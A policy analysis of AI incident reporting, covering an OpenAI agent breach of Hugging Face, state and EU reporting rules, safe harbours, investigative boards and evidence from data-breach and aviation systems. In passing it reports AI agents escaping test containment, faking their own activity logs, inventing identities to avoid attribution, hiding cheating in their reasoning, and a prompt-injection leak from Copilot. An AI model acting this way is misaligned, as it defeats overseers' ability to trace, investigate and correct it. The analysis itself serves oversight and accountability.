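A regulator can compare incidents across developers, demand more information and change the rules. When OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Regulators need detail for this work, but can often wait a few weeks for it. They are less useful during an attack. Arnold and Llerena expect that American states will often lack the resources and expertise to handle threats to national security.

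Security agencies and the police can help contain an incident and warn other likely targets, so they need a report quickly, even an incomplete one. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give developers at most 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify a government agency, so that the agency could coordinate any emergency response.

The people affected by an incident often need very little information to protect themselves. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it advised users to replace their access tokens, which let software log in to their accounts, and to review recent activity. Users could do both without knowing whose agents had attacked or why.

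Public disclosure also informs other developers and outside experts. OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and a confidential report to California probably would not have done so. Arnold and Llerena add that many of the best questions about the breach came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. GovAI notes that the public has learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. But a detailed public account can help attackers if the flaw is still open.

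### Do victims come last?

Neither New York's reporting section nor Moran's bill requires a developer to notify the organisation its model attacked. Officials could pass on the warning, but neither text obliges them to, so a government office could know about a break-in while the victim did not. This omission is serious because victims may not detect an attack themselves. Two of the three companies that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them.

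The federal Key Practices, which are voluntary, explicitly cover victims. Their Report stage includes coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer writes that the guidance also creates channels for sending information about incidents and near misses to the three agencies behind it. The guidance calls on developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and prepare an after-action report, which is far more than any state form requires.

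Even so, Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The order of the stages partly supports this criticism. Report is the last of the five, after Recover, in which the developer strengthens its containment before letting agents resume. A developer that followed the stages in order would contact the victim only after securing its own systems and perhaps restarting its tests.

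NIST, NSA and CISA probably did not intend this, since they tell developers to apply the practices throughout an incident and put affected parties first within the Report stage. But a developer in a crisis might well follow the printed order. Adding one sentence that tells developers to warn victims as soon as they have identified them would remove the ambiguity. OpenAI's proposed duty to notify affected organisations would go further by making the warning compulsory, at least for the break-ins it covers.

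### The White House demand

Hoefer recounts that the federal government began to ask more forcefully for reports in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and repair any damage quickly. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a channel for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The Key Practices came out the next day.

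"Immediately" is a shorter deadline than any in the table but, like the others, it does not specify when the reporting period starts. The demand also came before there was a process for meeting it. In early November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed information sharing, and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users, as areas for future work. There is still no general federal duty to report, so the demand seems to rest on political pressure.

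That pressure may be enough for companies that want the government's goodwill, but it is a poor substitute for a rule because developers cannot tell in advance which events officials will expect them to report. Putting a defence official in charge also makes reports more likely to reach people who can respond to an attack, though other developers may be less likely to learn much from them.

### Secrecy and learning

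Developers will write more candidly if they expect a report to stay private. Hoefer points out that a good report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A law can protect developers by limiting who may see a report or how officials and courts may use it. The second kind of protection, a safe harbour, raises separate questions about accountability.

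In California, Cal OES lets developers and members of the public file reports confidentially. New York exempts developers' reports from its freedom-of-information law, and the exemption still applies if the office shares a report with another agency. Moran's bill would exempt reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws. The Commerce Department could share them with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, but those agencies would have to follow the same restrictions.

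Arnold and Llerena worry that officials will share too little, because some state laws limit the sharing of what developers report about internal use, which may be the information that matters most for national security. This objection does not fit New York very well, because its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It can weigh trade secrets and security risks before doing so. Sharing between countries is also possible, since the EU AI Act allows confidentiality agreements with governments outside the EU.

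New York's law does much less for other developers. From January 2028 the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. If a developer reports a dangerous flaw in January 2027, its competitors might wait a year for an official account, which might be too vague to help them. Because only a few companies train frontier models, readers could probably guess which company was involved if there were only one or two incidents a year, unless the office removed most of the useful detail.

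Much of this conflict disappears if officials share the lesson without naming the company. Other developers need to know that agents can turn an internal software server into a route to the internet, but not which engineer advised against stopping the test. An agency could send a technical warning within days and keep the rest of the report confidential, though New York's law does not require its office to do this.

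### Speed and accuracy

Early reports are often wrong. KQED described Hugging Face's first post as reporting more than 17,000 automated actions "in a matter of hours". Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that Hugging Face later corrected its description of the attack's length. The campaign ran for about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach explains that the duration affects estimates of what the attackers could have reached and how far back investigators have to search the logs. A customer who trusted the first figure might have checked too short a period.

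Early reports are also incomplete. Fortune (2026) found in late July that, more than a week after Hugging Face's announcement, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

This is a reason to allow corrections, but only a weak reason to delay disclosure. Hugging Face's advice to replace access tokens was right whether the attack had lasted hours or days. Errors about the cause are more harmful when a regulator relies on them, because it might write a rule to fix the wrong problem. But a regulator can usually wait for a better explanation before writing a rule.

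Reporting also takes up staff time when the developer most needs it. Arnold and Llerena think that only a small number of the most severe incidents need a rapid response from the authorities, and that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow a more relaxed timeline. They are probably right about the full report. Their argument is less convincing if it also covers the first warning, because an attacker can use stolen credentials until somebody replaces them.

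### Brief notice first, full report later

The usual approach is to report in stages. If rapid reporting would interfere with stopping the harm, Arnold and Llerena would let the developer send a simple notice first and a thorough report once it has resolved the incident or when officials ask. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and the Code of Practice already use staged reporting. Under the Code, a developer must follow its first report with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

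Moran's bill would also require supplementary reports as new facts emerged, and would instruct the Commerce Department to allow for incomplete facts in the first report. New York requires only the initial report, with its short plain statement, though a developer "may" file an amended report if it learns more.

OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face breach shows that a developer can report an incident in stages. OpenAI published a notice on 21 July, an update on 29 July that named its outside advisers, and its findings on 26 August. No rule governed these stages, so OpenAI could leave the May and June warnings out of the first two.

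The most developed voluntary scheme is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The draft cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent. A neutral body would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish guidance. That guidance could include tests and detection rules for other organisations to reuse, which would be one way to share lessons from an incident without identifying the organisation involved.

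Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the proposed timeline:

1. Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and notify customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure.
2. They send SAFE an initial confidential report within four business days.
3. They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate and subject to security and other limits.
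4. They provide an update on their fixes within 90 days.

Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the agents' prompts, actions and permissions. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer could not avoid reporting an event on the grounds that its model had believed it was in a simulation.

If OpenAI had been a member and the deadlines had run from 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, it would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 24 July and publish a preliminary one by 19 August. Its brief statement of 21 July might have counted as the public report, depending on what SAFE would accept as "factual".

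SAFE puts victims first, and in that respect it is better designed than the New York law. Its weakness is that membership is voluntary. The Linux Foundation does not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the contributors. The leading developers have an older agreement, made through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In a comparison made before the incidents of 2026, the Future of Life Institute found the details of how they use this agreement unclear. It also found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

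## What happens after a report

Reporting an incident doesn't prevent another unless someone finds out why it happened and changes something. Sidhu and colleagues observe that collecting information about AI incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself. OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face breach is consistent with this, although no law was involved. Staff had rebuilt the compromised server, but any checks they made on the repair did not reveal the agents' other way out.

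### From report to correction

Turning a report into a correction takes six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence before routine deletion or a repair destroys it.
2. Reconstruct what happened, in order, on every system involved.
3. Work out the causes.
4. Fix them.
5. Check the fix by trying to make the failure happen again.
6. Tell other developers, who may have the same weakness.

Preserving evidence is the most urgent step because it can't be done later. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, an early-stage proposal for incident response, advises doing it before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. Anthropic could hardly have revised its explanation of its models' break-ins in September if it had kept only its first summary.

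### The evidence an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need to explain an agent's behaviour. The first three rows below follow its list. The fourth, records of how the organisation itself made decisions, comes from Sidhu and colleagues.

| Evidence | What it includes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, timestamps | What the agent did and what set it off |
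| System configuration | Exact model version, settings, record of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the problem |
| Tools and permissions | Which tools the agent had, how it got access, what errors occurred | Whether it had more access than the task required |
| The developer's decisions | Documented safeguards, assumptions about risk, approvals and escalations | Whether management contributed |

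Outsiders can conclude little without this material, as a 2025 case shows. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories described the attack. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the advisories whether the assistant had misidentified the hidden commands as the user's, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those failures might need different fixes, and only someone with the logs could tell which had occurred.

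Logs can also be unreliable. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the cheating. The agents in the Hugging Face breach also faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers therefore need to record agents' actions using systems separate from the agents, and store the records where the agents can't alter them.

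Investigators may also have to rerun the agent, which requires the same model version in the same environment. Agents do not behave identically on every run, so one rerun without an incident proves little.

### What developers keep, and for how long

According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

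The companies that use AI systems may keep even less. Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that its customers lack logs of prompts and responses, histories of model versions and records of agents' decisions, and warns that such data will not exist unless it is collected before an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that organisations keep at least the prompts, the outputs, and records of the agent's tool use and searches of stored documents.

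Keeping records for thirty days would have been too short for most of the known incidents of 2026. Anthropic found several of its cases only after two months or more, which was possible because it had kept records of its own tests for longer than its default for customers. Six months of records would have covered every case in the earlier table of detection times, though undiscovered failures could be older.

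Keeping records longer increases the risk to users' privacy. Prompts can contain medical questions, legal problems and business secrets, and the theft of a larger archive would expose more of them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

That difference may allow a compromise. Most of the year's known incidents happened during testing or training, where the logs usually contain much less about customers, so a law could require developers to keep those logs for a long time with only a modest loss of privacy. Those logs can still expose users, because developers sometimes train on user data, and OpenAI's agents have leaked ChatGPT users' images. For ordinary customer use, Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a limited period by default, which the developer would extend if an incident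 needed investigation. They would also allow longer storage where agents do riskier work, such as spending a user's money. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could get the complete versions on request.

### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. "Cognitive" here describes observable mistakes and does not imply that an agent has a human-like mind.

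Anthropic's three break-ins seem to involve all of these. The models were falsely told that they were in a simulation, which was a contextual factor, and they misread evidence to the contrary, which was a cognitive error. Their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task probably came from training. Disconnecting the machines would correct only the contextual factor, and the same models could cause trouble again wherever they had a connection.

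A developer with full access may still be unsure what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. It later said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together.

Aviation investigators also look beyond the immediate mistake. One of their classification systems, which Ezell and colleagues describe, starts with the unsafe act and then covers the conditions behind it, the supervision and the organisation. At OpenAI, on-call staff advised that stopping a suspicious run was unnecessary, and the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the agents' message board was. Investigators who looked only at the model would miss these two facts, which are among the most useful lessons, because no log of an agent's actions would contain them.

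### The Respond and Recover stages

In the Respond stage, the federal Key Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, as well as mitigating and shutting down undesired activity. The Recover stage calls for verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume.

The two Respond practices can conflict, because shutting an agent down may destroy the evidence. The agencies recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure, which a developer would normally delete after a run, so the logs need to be saved elsewhere while the agent is still running. Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act addresses a similar problem. It requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to Standard Intelligence's compliance guide *Incident Response*. The guide advises preserving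 evidence before any repair unless the system is actively causing harm. That exception is sensible because stopping an attack matters more than preserving logs. But Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, a separate legal category from general-purpose models, and would probably not cover a frontier model in a closed test.

The Recover practice addresses OpenAI's mistake of restarting its tests too soon in July. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart work, after learning of the risks. Their involvement might have helped at OpenAI if they had known about the May warnings.

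### What GovAI would add

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for improving incident reporting. Two would widen the range of events that developers report. The other five concern what happens after a report, and the table compares them with existing law.

| Recommendation | State laws | EU regime |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Not required | Not required; the developer analyses the root cause itself |
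| More reliable attribution of agents | No duty to make agents traceable | No duty to make agents traceable |
| A list of the data developers must preserve | None | Five years for documentation, but no detailed list of logs |
| A trial of safe harbours | Confidentiality, but no general shield from liability | Confidentiality, but no general shield from liability |
| Plans to fix failures, checks that developers carry them out, and shared lessons | New York's form does not ask for a plan | Reports must cover corrective measures; no routine sharing across the industry |

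Attribution means identifying whose agent did something. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know whose agent was responsible. A developer could attach a signed identifier to its agents' internet traffic, but it would have to do so at a gateway the agents don't control, because an agent might remove the identifier. In AISI's test, one agent invented several identities and would presumably have removed a label it found inconvenient. Even a gateway fails if agents find a way around it, as OpenAI's did. Developers would therefore also need searchable records of their agents' activity, so that a victim could send them the time and details of an attack and ask whether any records matched.

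The follow-up recommendation would probably be the easiest to adopt. An official could ask a developer what it changed, how it tested the change and whether the failure has recurred. Those questions require much less expertise than finding the cause, and the answers would fit naturally in the EU's final report.

An independent investigation costs much more, which is presumably why GovAI would reserve it for serious cases. GovAI says the voluntary inquiries after the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

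### Candour and liability

The most useful part of a report is often the most damaging in court. For example, other developers would benefit from knowing that OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing a server in June and let the run continue, but the same information would help a lawyer suing OpenAI for negligence.

The legal risk may soon grow. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Liability gives developers a strong reason to prevent break-ins, but also a reason to say as little as possible about any that have happened.

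Penalties for vague reports may not outweigh a developer's fear that a candid report will help victims sue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a victim has a 10% chance of winning $100 million if the report is vague and a 30% chance if it is candid. Candour then raises the developer's expected damages by $20 million. A $1 million fine for vagueness would not persuade the developer to be candid, even if officials detected every vague report.

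A safe harbour would remove much of the risk of reporting by limiting how anyone can use a report against the company that filed it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme and sanctioning those that misreport negligently or deliberately.

Confidentiality alone gives companies limited protection, because a regulator can still act on what it reads. The European AI Office opened an investigation after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. Investigating is part of a regulator's job, but it may lead other companies' lawyers to recommend shorter reports.

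The objection to a safe harbour is that it could shield negligence. If a company connects a hacking test to the internet by mistake and its agents steal from someone, a broad safe harbour might let it report the facts and owe the victim nothing. Developers would then have less reason to check that their tests are isolated from the internet. A company might even put all the embarrassing facts into its report so that no court could use them.

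It is also unclear how much developers need a safe harbour. OpenAI eventually published its earlier warnings without one. Public pressure can evidently push developers to be open in a famous case, but it is less likely to do so when a developer finds an intrusion that nobody else knows about.

One compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, as the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 does. Under that law, courts may not admit a report, or documents that a company created solely to prepare it, but plaintiffs can still seek the original logs and emails and question the staff. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI, but it would have to build its case without OpenAI's analysis of what went wrong. The rule works only if the original records survive, so companies also need a duty to preserve them. Companies would still have some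 incentive to hide things, because a company that fears its emails will be used against it may discourage staff from writing them.

Another design withdraws protection from the worst conduct. EU aviation law generally protects staff who report their mistakes, but not those who acted wilfully or with serious disregard of an obvious risk. It mainly protects individuals, whereas a safe harbour for AI would have to protect companies, which can pay damages more easily and so deserve less sympathy. The line between protected and unprotected conduct is also uncertain where an industry lacks settled standards. People could reasonably disagree about whether restarting the tests on 7 July was an ordinary error or reckless, and a developer that feared being found reckless would have the strongest reason to conceal the incident.

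Protecting the report but not the underlying facts seems the better starting point, because victims keep their claims and courts do not have to judge recklessness before deciding what is protected. The protection should lapse if the report is knowingly false. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is wise, since nobody knows how much more AI developers would disclose if protected.

### Who should investigate

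In American aviation, airlines operate the aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or change a rule. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer but may reject.

This separation means the regulator does not have to investigate itself when it may have contributed to an accident, for example by approving a bad design. People may also speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish them. Federal law reinforces this by keeping the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can use the factual evidence its investigators collect. The airline and the manufacturer take part in the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides the probable cause.

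AI developers largely control the investigations into their own incidents. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that they set the scope, terms and length of the access they give to outside organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. CyberScoop adds that critics think the companies rely too heavily on a few small research groups and ask why they don't hire established incident response firms. Such firms would know more about computer break-ins, though perhaps less about why a model misbehaves. They would also still be working for the developer.

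Before these incidents, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, had proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Five members would lead the board, with no more than three from one party. The president would appoint them for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. The board could subpoena witnesses and would examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight as well as incidents, but it would not assign legal fault.

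The proposed board resembles the NTSB, but its scope may be too narrow. It would review only hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would qualify only if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, and the attack on Australia's Medicare portal might not qualify.

Investigators might also need to run the model, examine its internal computations and test whether the same failure recurs, which a subpoena for documents and testimony would not let them do. Taking a copy of the model away would create another opportunity for theft, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure access on their own premises or build special interfaces with technical support. They point to the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Those tests show that such access is practical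 when a developer agrees to it, but an investigator would need a right to it even when the developer objects.

Staffing is a harder problem. Markey's bill lists engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, who could reconstruct a break-in. The board would also need people who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour, and AI companies compete for them. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their tests because there is too much data for people to read. A public investigator would probably need AI tools too, and might have to get them from the companies it was investigating.

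Still, a small team with good access can learn a lot. The three outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach discovered the faked logs with only six days at OpenAI's offices. AISI shows that a government can recruit people with the necessary skills, although some of AISI's own tests go wrong and it could not credibly investigate itself. A board seems feasible if Congress funds competitive salaries and the board examines only a handful of serious incidents a year, leaving the rest to developers and regulators.

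It would also need protection from politics. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major hacks but had no power to subpoena evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. Creating the new body by statute and giving its members fixed terms would make such a dismissal harder.

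Some Republicans also support a new board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November bill that would set up a board to review cyber and AI incidents. But *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in early December House Democrats were signalling investigations of AI companies and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Congressional investigators can demand documents and embarrass executives, but they are poorly equipped to rerun a model and find out why it broke into a server.

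## What reporting duties have done in other industries

Much of the case for AI incident reporting relies on comparisons with older industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on the history of consumer products and energy, and CSET's proposal draws on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Many industries with reporting duties have become safer, but over the same decades they also got better equipment, better training and stricter rules, so their improved safety does not by itself show that reporting helped.

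A reporting duty could make an industry safer in three ways. It could get information to people who can act on it, such as a customer who cancels a stolen card. It could deter carelessness, because companies dislike bad publicity. And it could let other companies learn from a failure before they repeat it.

### How the systems differ

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It classifies the systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what the recipient does after receiving a report.

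The table applies five of these dimensions to seven American systems.

| System | Main goal | Who reports to whom | Compulsory | Reporter publicly named | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State data breach laws | Accountability and protecting victims | Organisations to consumers, and in many states to a regulator | Yes | Usually | Consumers protect themselves; the state may sue |
| Aviation accident reports | Learning | Airlines to government | Yes | Yes | Independent investigation and a public report |
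| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Learning | Pilots and other staff to NASA | No | No | Warnings about hazards |
| Automated vehicle crash reports | Accountability | Manufacturers and operators to the road safety regulator | Yes | Yes | Investigation or recall |
| Medical device reports | Accountability | Manufacturers and hospitals to the drug and device regulator | Yes | Manufacturers are | Safety warning or recall |
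| Public companies' cyber filings | Accountability | Companies to investors | Yes | Yes | Investors sell shares or sue |
| Critical infrastructure cyber reports | Government awareness | Operators to CISA | Once the rule takes effect | No | Warnings to other operators |

Few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim explain that the two goals usually call for opposite designs, since people volunteer less information to an agency that might fine them. Their study is useful for choosing a design, but they did not weigh the costs and benefits of having a reporting system.

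### Better information: data breach laws

The best statistical evidence comes from data breach laws, which require an organisation to tell people when it has lost control of their personal information. California's took effect in 2003, and every other state had followed by 2018. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

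Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made the first such comparison in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* They used identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and adjusted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average, a modest effect. The data are imperfect because many victims never complain. In one survey they cite, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had got their information.

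A later study, Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), used synthetic control to estimate which parts of these laws work. This method compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it. The weights are chosen so that the average closely tracks the adopting state's rate of identity theft reports before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after adoption.

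| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| A state's first breach law | −5.55% |
| Organisations must notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Organisations must notify consumers within a fixed time | −9.32% |
| Organisations must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.40% |
| No exemption for breaches that the organisation considers low-risk | +4.91% |

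The result for regulators is encouraging for supporters of AI reporting, but its cause is uncertain. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may deter unsafe practices. Kesari puts more weight on the regulator's ability to act, since a regulator has more expertise and resources than an ordinary consumer. The result for credit agencies favours Kesari's explanation, because a credit agency can help people guard against fraud but cannot fine a careless company.

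Fixed deadlines also seem to help, but only 20 US states give a number of days for notifying consumers, and most others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay" (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 2026). The EU AI Act uses nearly the same phrase for serious incidents, though its Code of Practice adds numerical deadlines.

The surprising increase in the last row may have occurred because people who receive many notices about harmless breaches stop reading them. More notices might also lead more victims to complain without any increase in theft, but Kesari finds little evidence for that. If the first explanation is right, it is a reason not to notify the public of every AI anomaly. It is a weaker reason not to report anomalies to an agency, whose staff can sort them.

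Exemptions can also create loopholes. Many states excused companies from reporting the loss of encrypted data without specifying whether they had to report it if the thief also took the key. Identity theft reports fell by about 10% in states that closed this gap. California's exclusion of deception during certain AI tests could create a similar problem, because a company can dispute whether the exclusion applies.

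These findings are disputed. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, compared states from 2005 to 2019 and found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. They found less identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period. They suspect that inconsistent standards and poor public access to the information made the laws ineffective.

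Their result for breaches is weaker evidence against the laws than it looks. Companies can keep breaches secret before a law takes effect, so a law can raise the number of known breaches even while the true number falls. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches for this reason. The result for identity theft is stronger evidence, because victims could complain whether or not their state had a law. However, 45 states had laws by the end of 2009, which leaves few states without one to compare in later years. The laws probably helped a little at first, but nobody seems to have shown a lasting benefit.

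Part of this applies to AI. When agents steal credentials, warning the victims promptly should help, because they can replace the credentials, much as consumers can freeze their credit reports.

### Deterrence: does bad publicity hurt?

Publicity has changed behaviour in some industries. Romanosky and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie, who found that when restaurants had to disclose their hygiene ratings, inspection scores rose and foodborne illness fell. They also cite studies of the US Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report their emissions. Companies' share prices fell by about 0.3% on the day of the first disclosure, and the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions the most.

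Data breaches seem to cost companies less. One study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that share prices fell 0.6% on the day companies disclosed a privacy breach, and that the fall did not last.

Customers may not react much either. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that criminals had stolen card details from Home Depot, an American home improvement retailer, apparently without the company's knowledge. They took about 56 million card numbers over several months. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used a large bank's debit card records to follow sales at 302 stores for 20 weeks. They compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby, so those stores should have lost more business. The researchers found no evidence that they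 did, and concluded that breach disclosure laws may be ineffective.

That conclusion is too strong for one retailer. The estimated effect on sales is close to zero, but the margin of error includes a fall of 15%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison also could not detect a loss that affected all the stores equally.

Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, compared companies as states adopted their laws and, contrary to Vaaler and Greenwood, found that companies suffered significantly fewer breaches afterwards. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with technical expertise and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls. These management changes make their finding more believable, since they show a way the laws could have worked even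 if customers did not leave.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, relies on publicity too. Under a rule it adopted in July 2023, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. There is little evidence yet on whether the rule has made companies more secure, but it illustrates two problems with triggers that depend on a company's judgement. The four days do not start until the company has decided, and some companies have disclosed incidents without deciding whether they were material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to stop reporting such incidents under the new form item, which was created for material ones, because doing so could confuse investors.

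Restaurant ratings probably work better than breach notices because a diner can compare two restaurants and choose the cleaner one. A business could in principle compare AI models the same way, but it may care more about what the models can do. Governments seem likelier to put pressure on AI developers, as the White House did in October.

Developers have less reason to fear bad publicity under the American state laws, because California lets them file reports confidentially and New York will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. These laws therefore have to work mainly by informing officials or by helping other developers learn.

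### Learning across companies: aviation and rail

Aviation is the usual model for learning from failure. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) summarises the international rules, which require each country to have an independent authority that investigates accidents, as well as serious incidents involving aircraft above 2,250 kg. The authority must publish its final report, so every airline can read what went wrong.

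The United States also has a voluntary system for smaller problems, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim credit it with finding hazards that no other source had revealed.

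Flying has become much safer since then, but nobody can say how much ASRS contributed. Researchers have no comparable group of American airlines that went without it, and aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The evidence that aviation learns from reports is therefore mostly a large collection of examples. These are strong because investigators can often trace a new procedure or a redesigned part to a particular accident, but they don't show how many lives were saved.

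Voluntary reporting may also drop when people feel safest. Kolomiiets cites a statistical study of American commercial aviation by Gao and colleagues, who found that past accidents help to predict later voluntary reports. A plausible explanation is that accidents prompt people to report by reminding them why small problems matter, though the finding does not prove this. Anthropic's search of its test records in July, which OpenAI's disclosure prompted, fits this pattern.

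Fear of blame also discourages people from reporting incidents. Kioulepoglou and colleagues interviewed pilots operating in Greece and found that they withheld reports because they feared blame, stigma and damage to their careers. Interviews cannot measure how many reports are withheld for these reasons. In a survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the courts could not obtain the report.

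Reporting can be nearly complete when people have little to fear from it. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems, perhaps because few people would blame a pilot for such a collision. An engineer who let a suspicious AI test continue would have much more reason to fear blame. This supports trying a safe harbour for AI reports, although most of the evidence concerns individuals, and the AI laws place the duty on companies.

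Copying ASRS does not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration created a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS. It also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI. Wei and Heim add that competition may make AI developers reluctant to share, and that a regulator on very friendly terms with developers could end up serving the industry.

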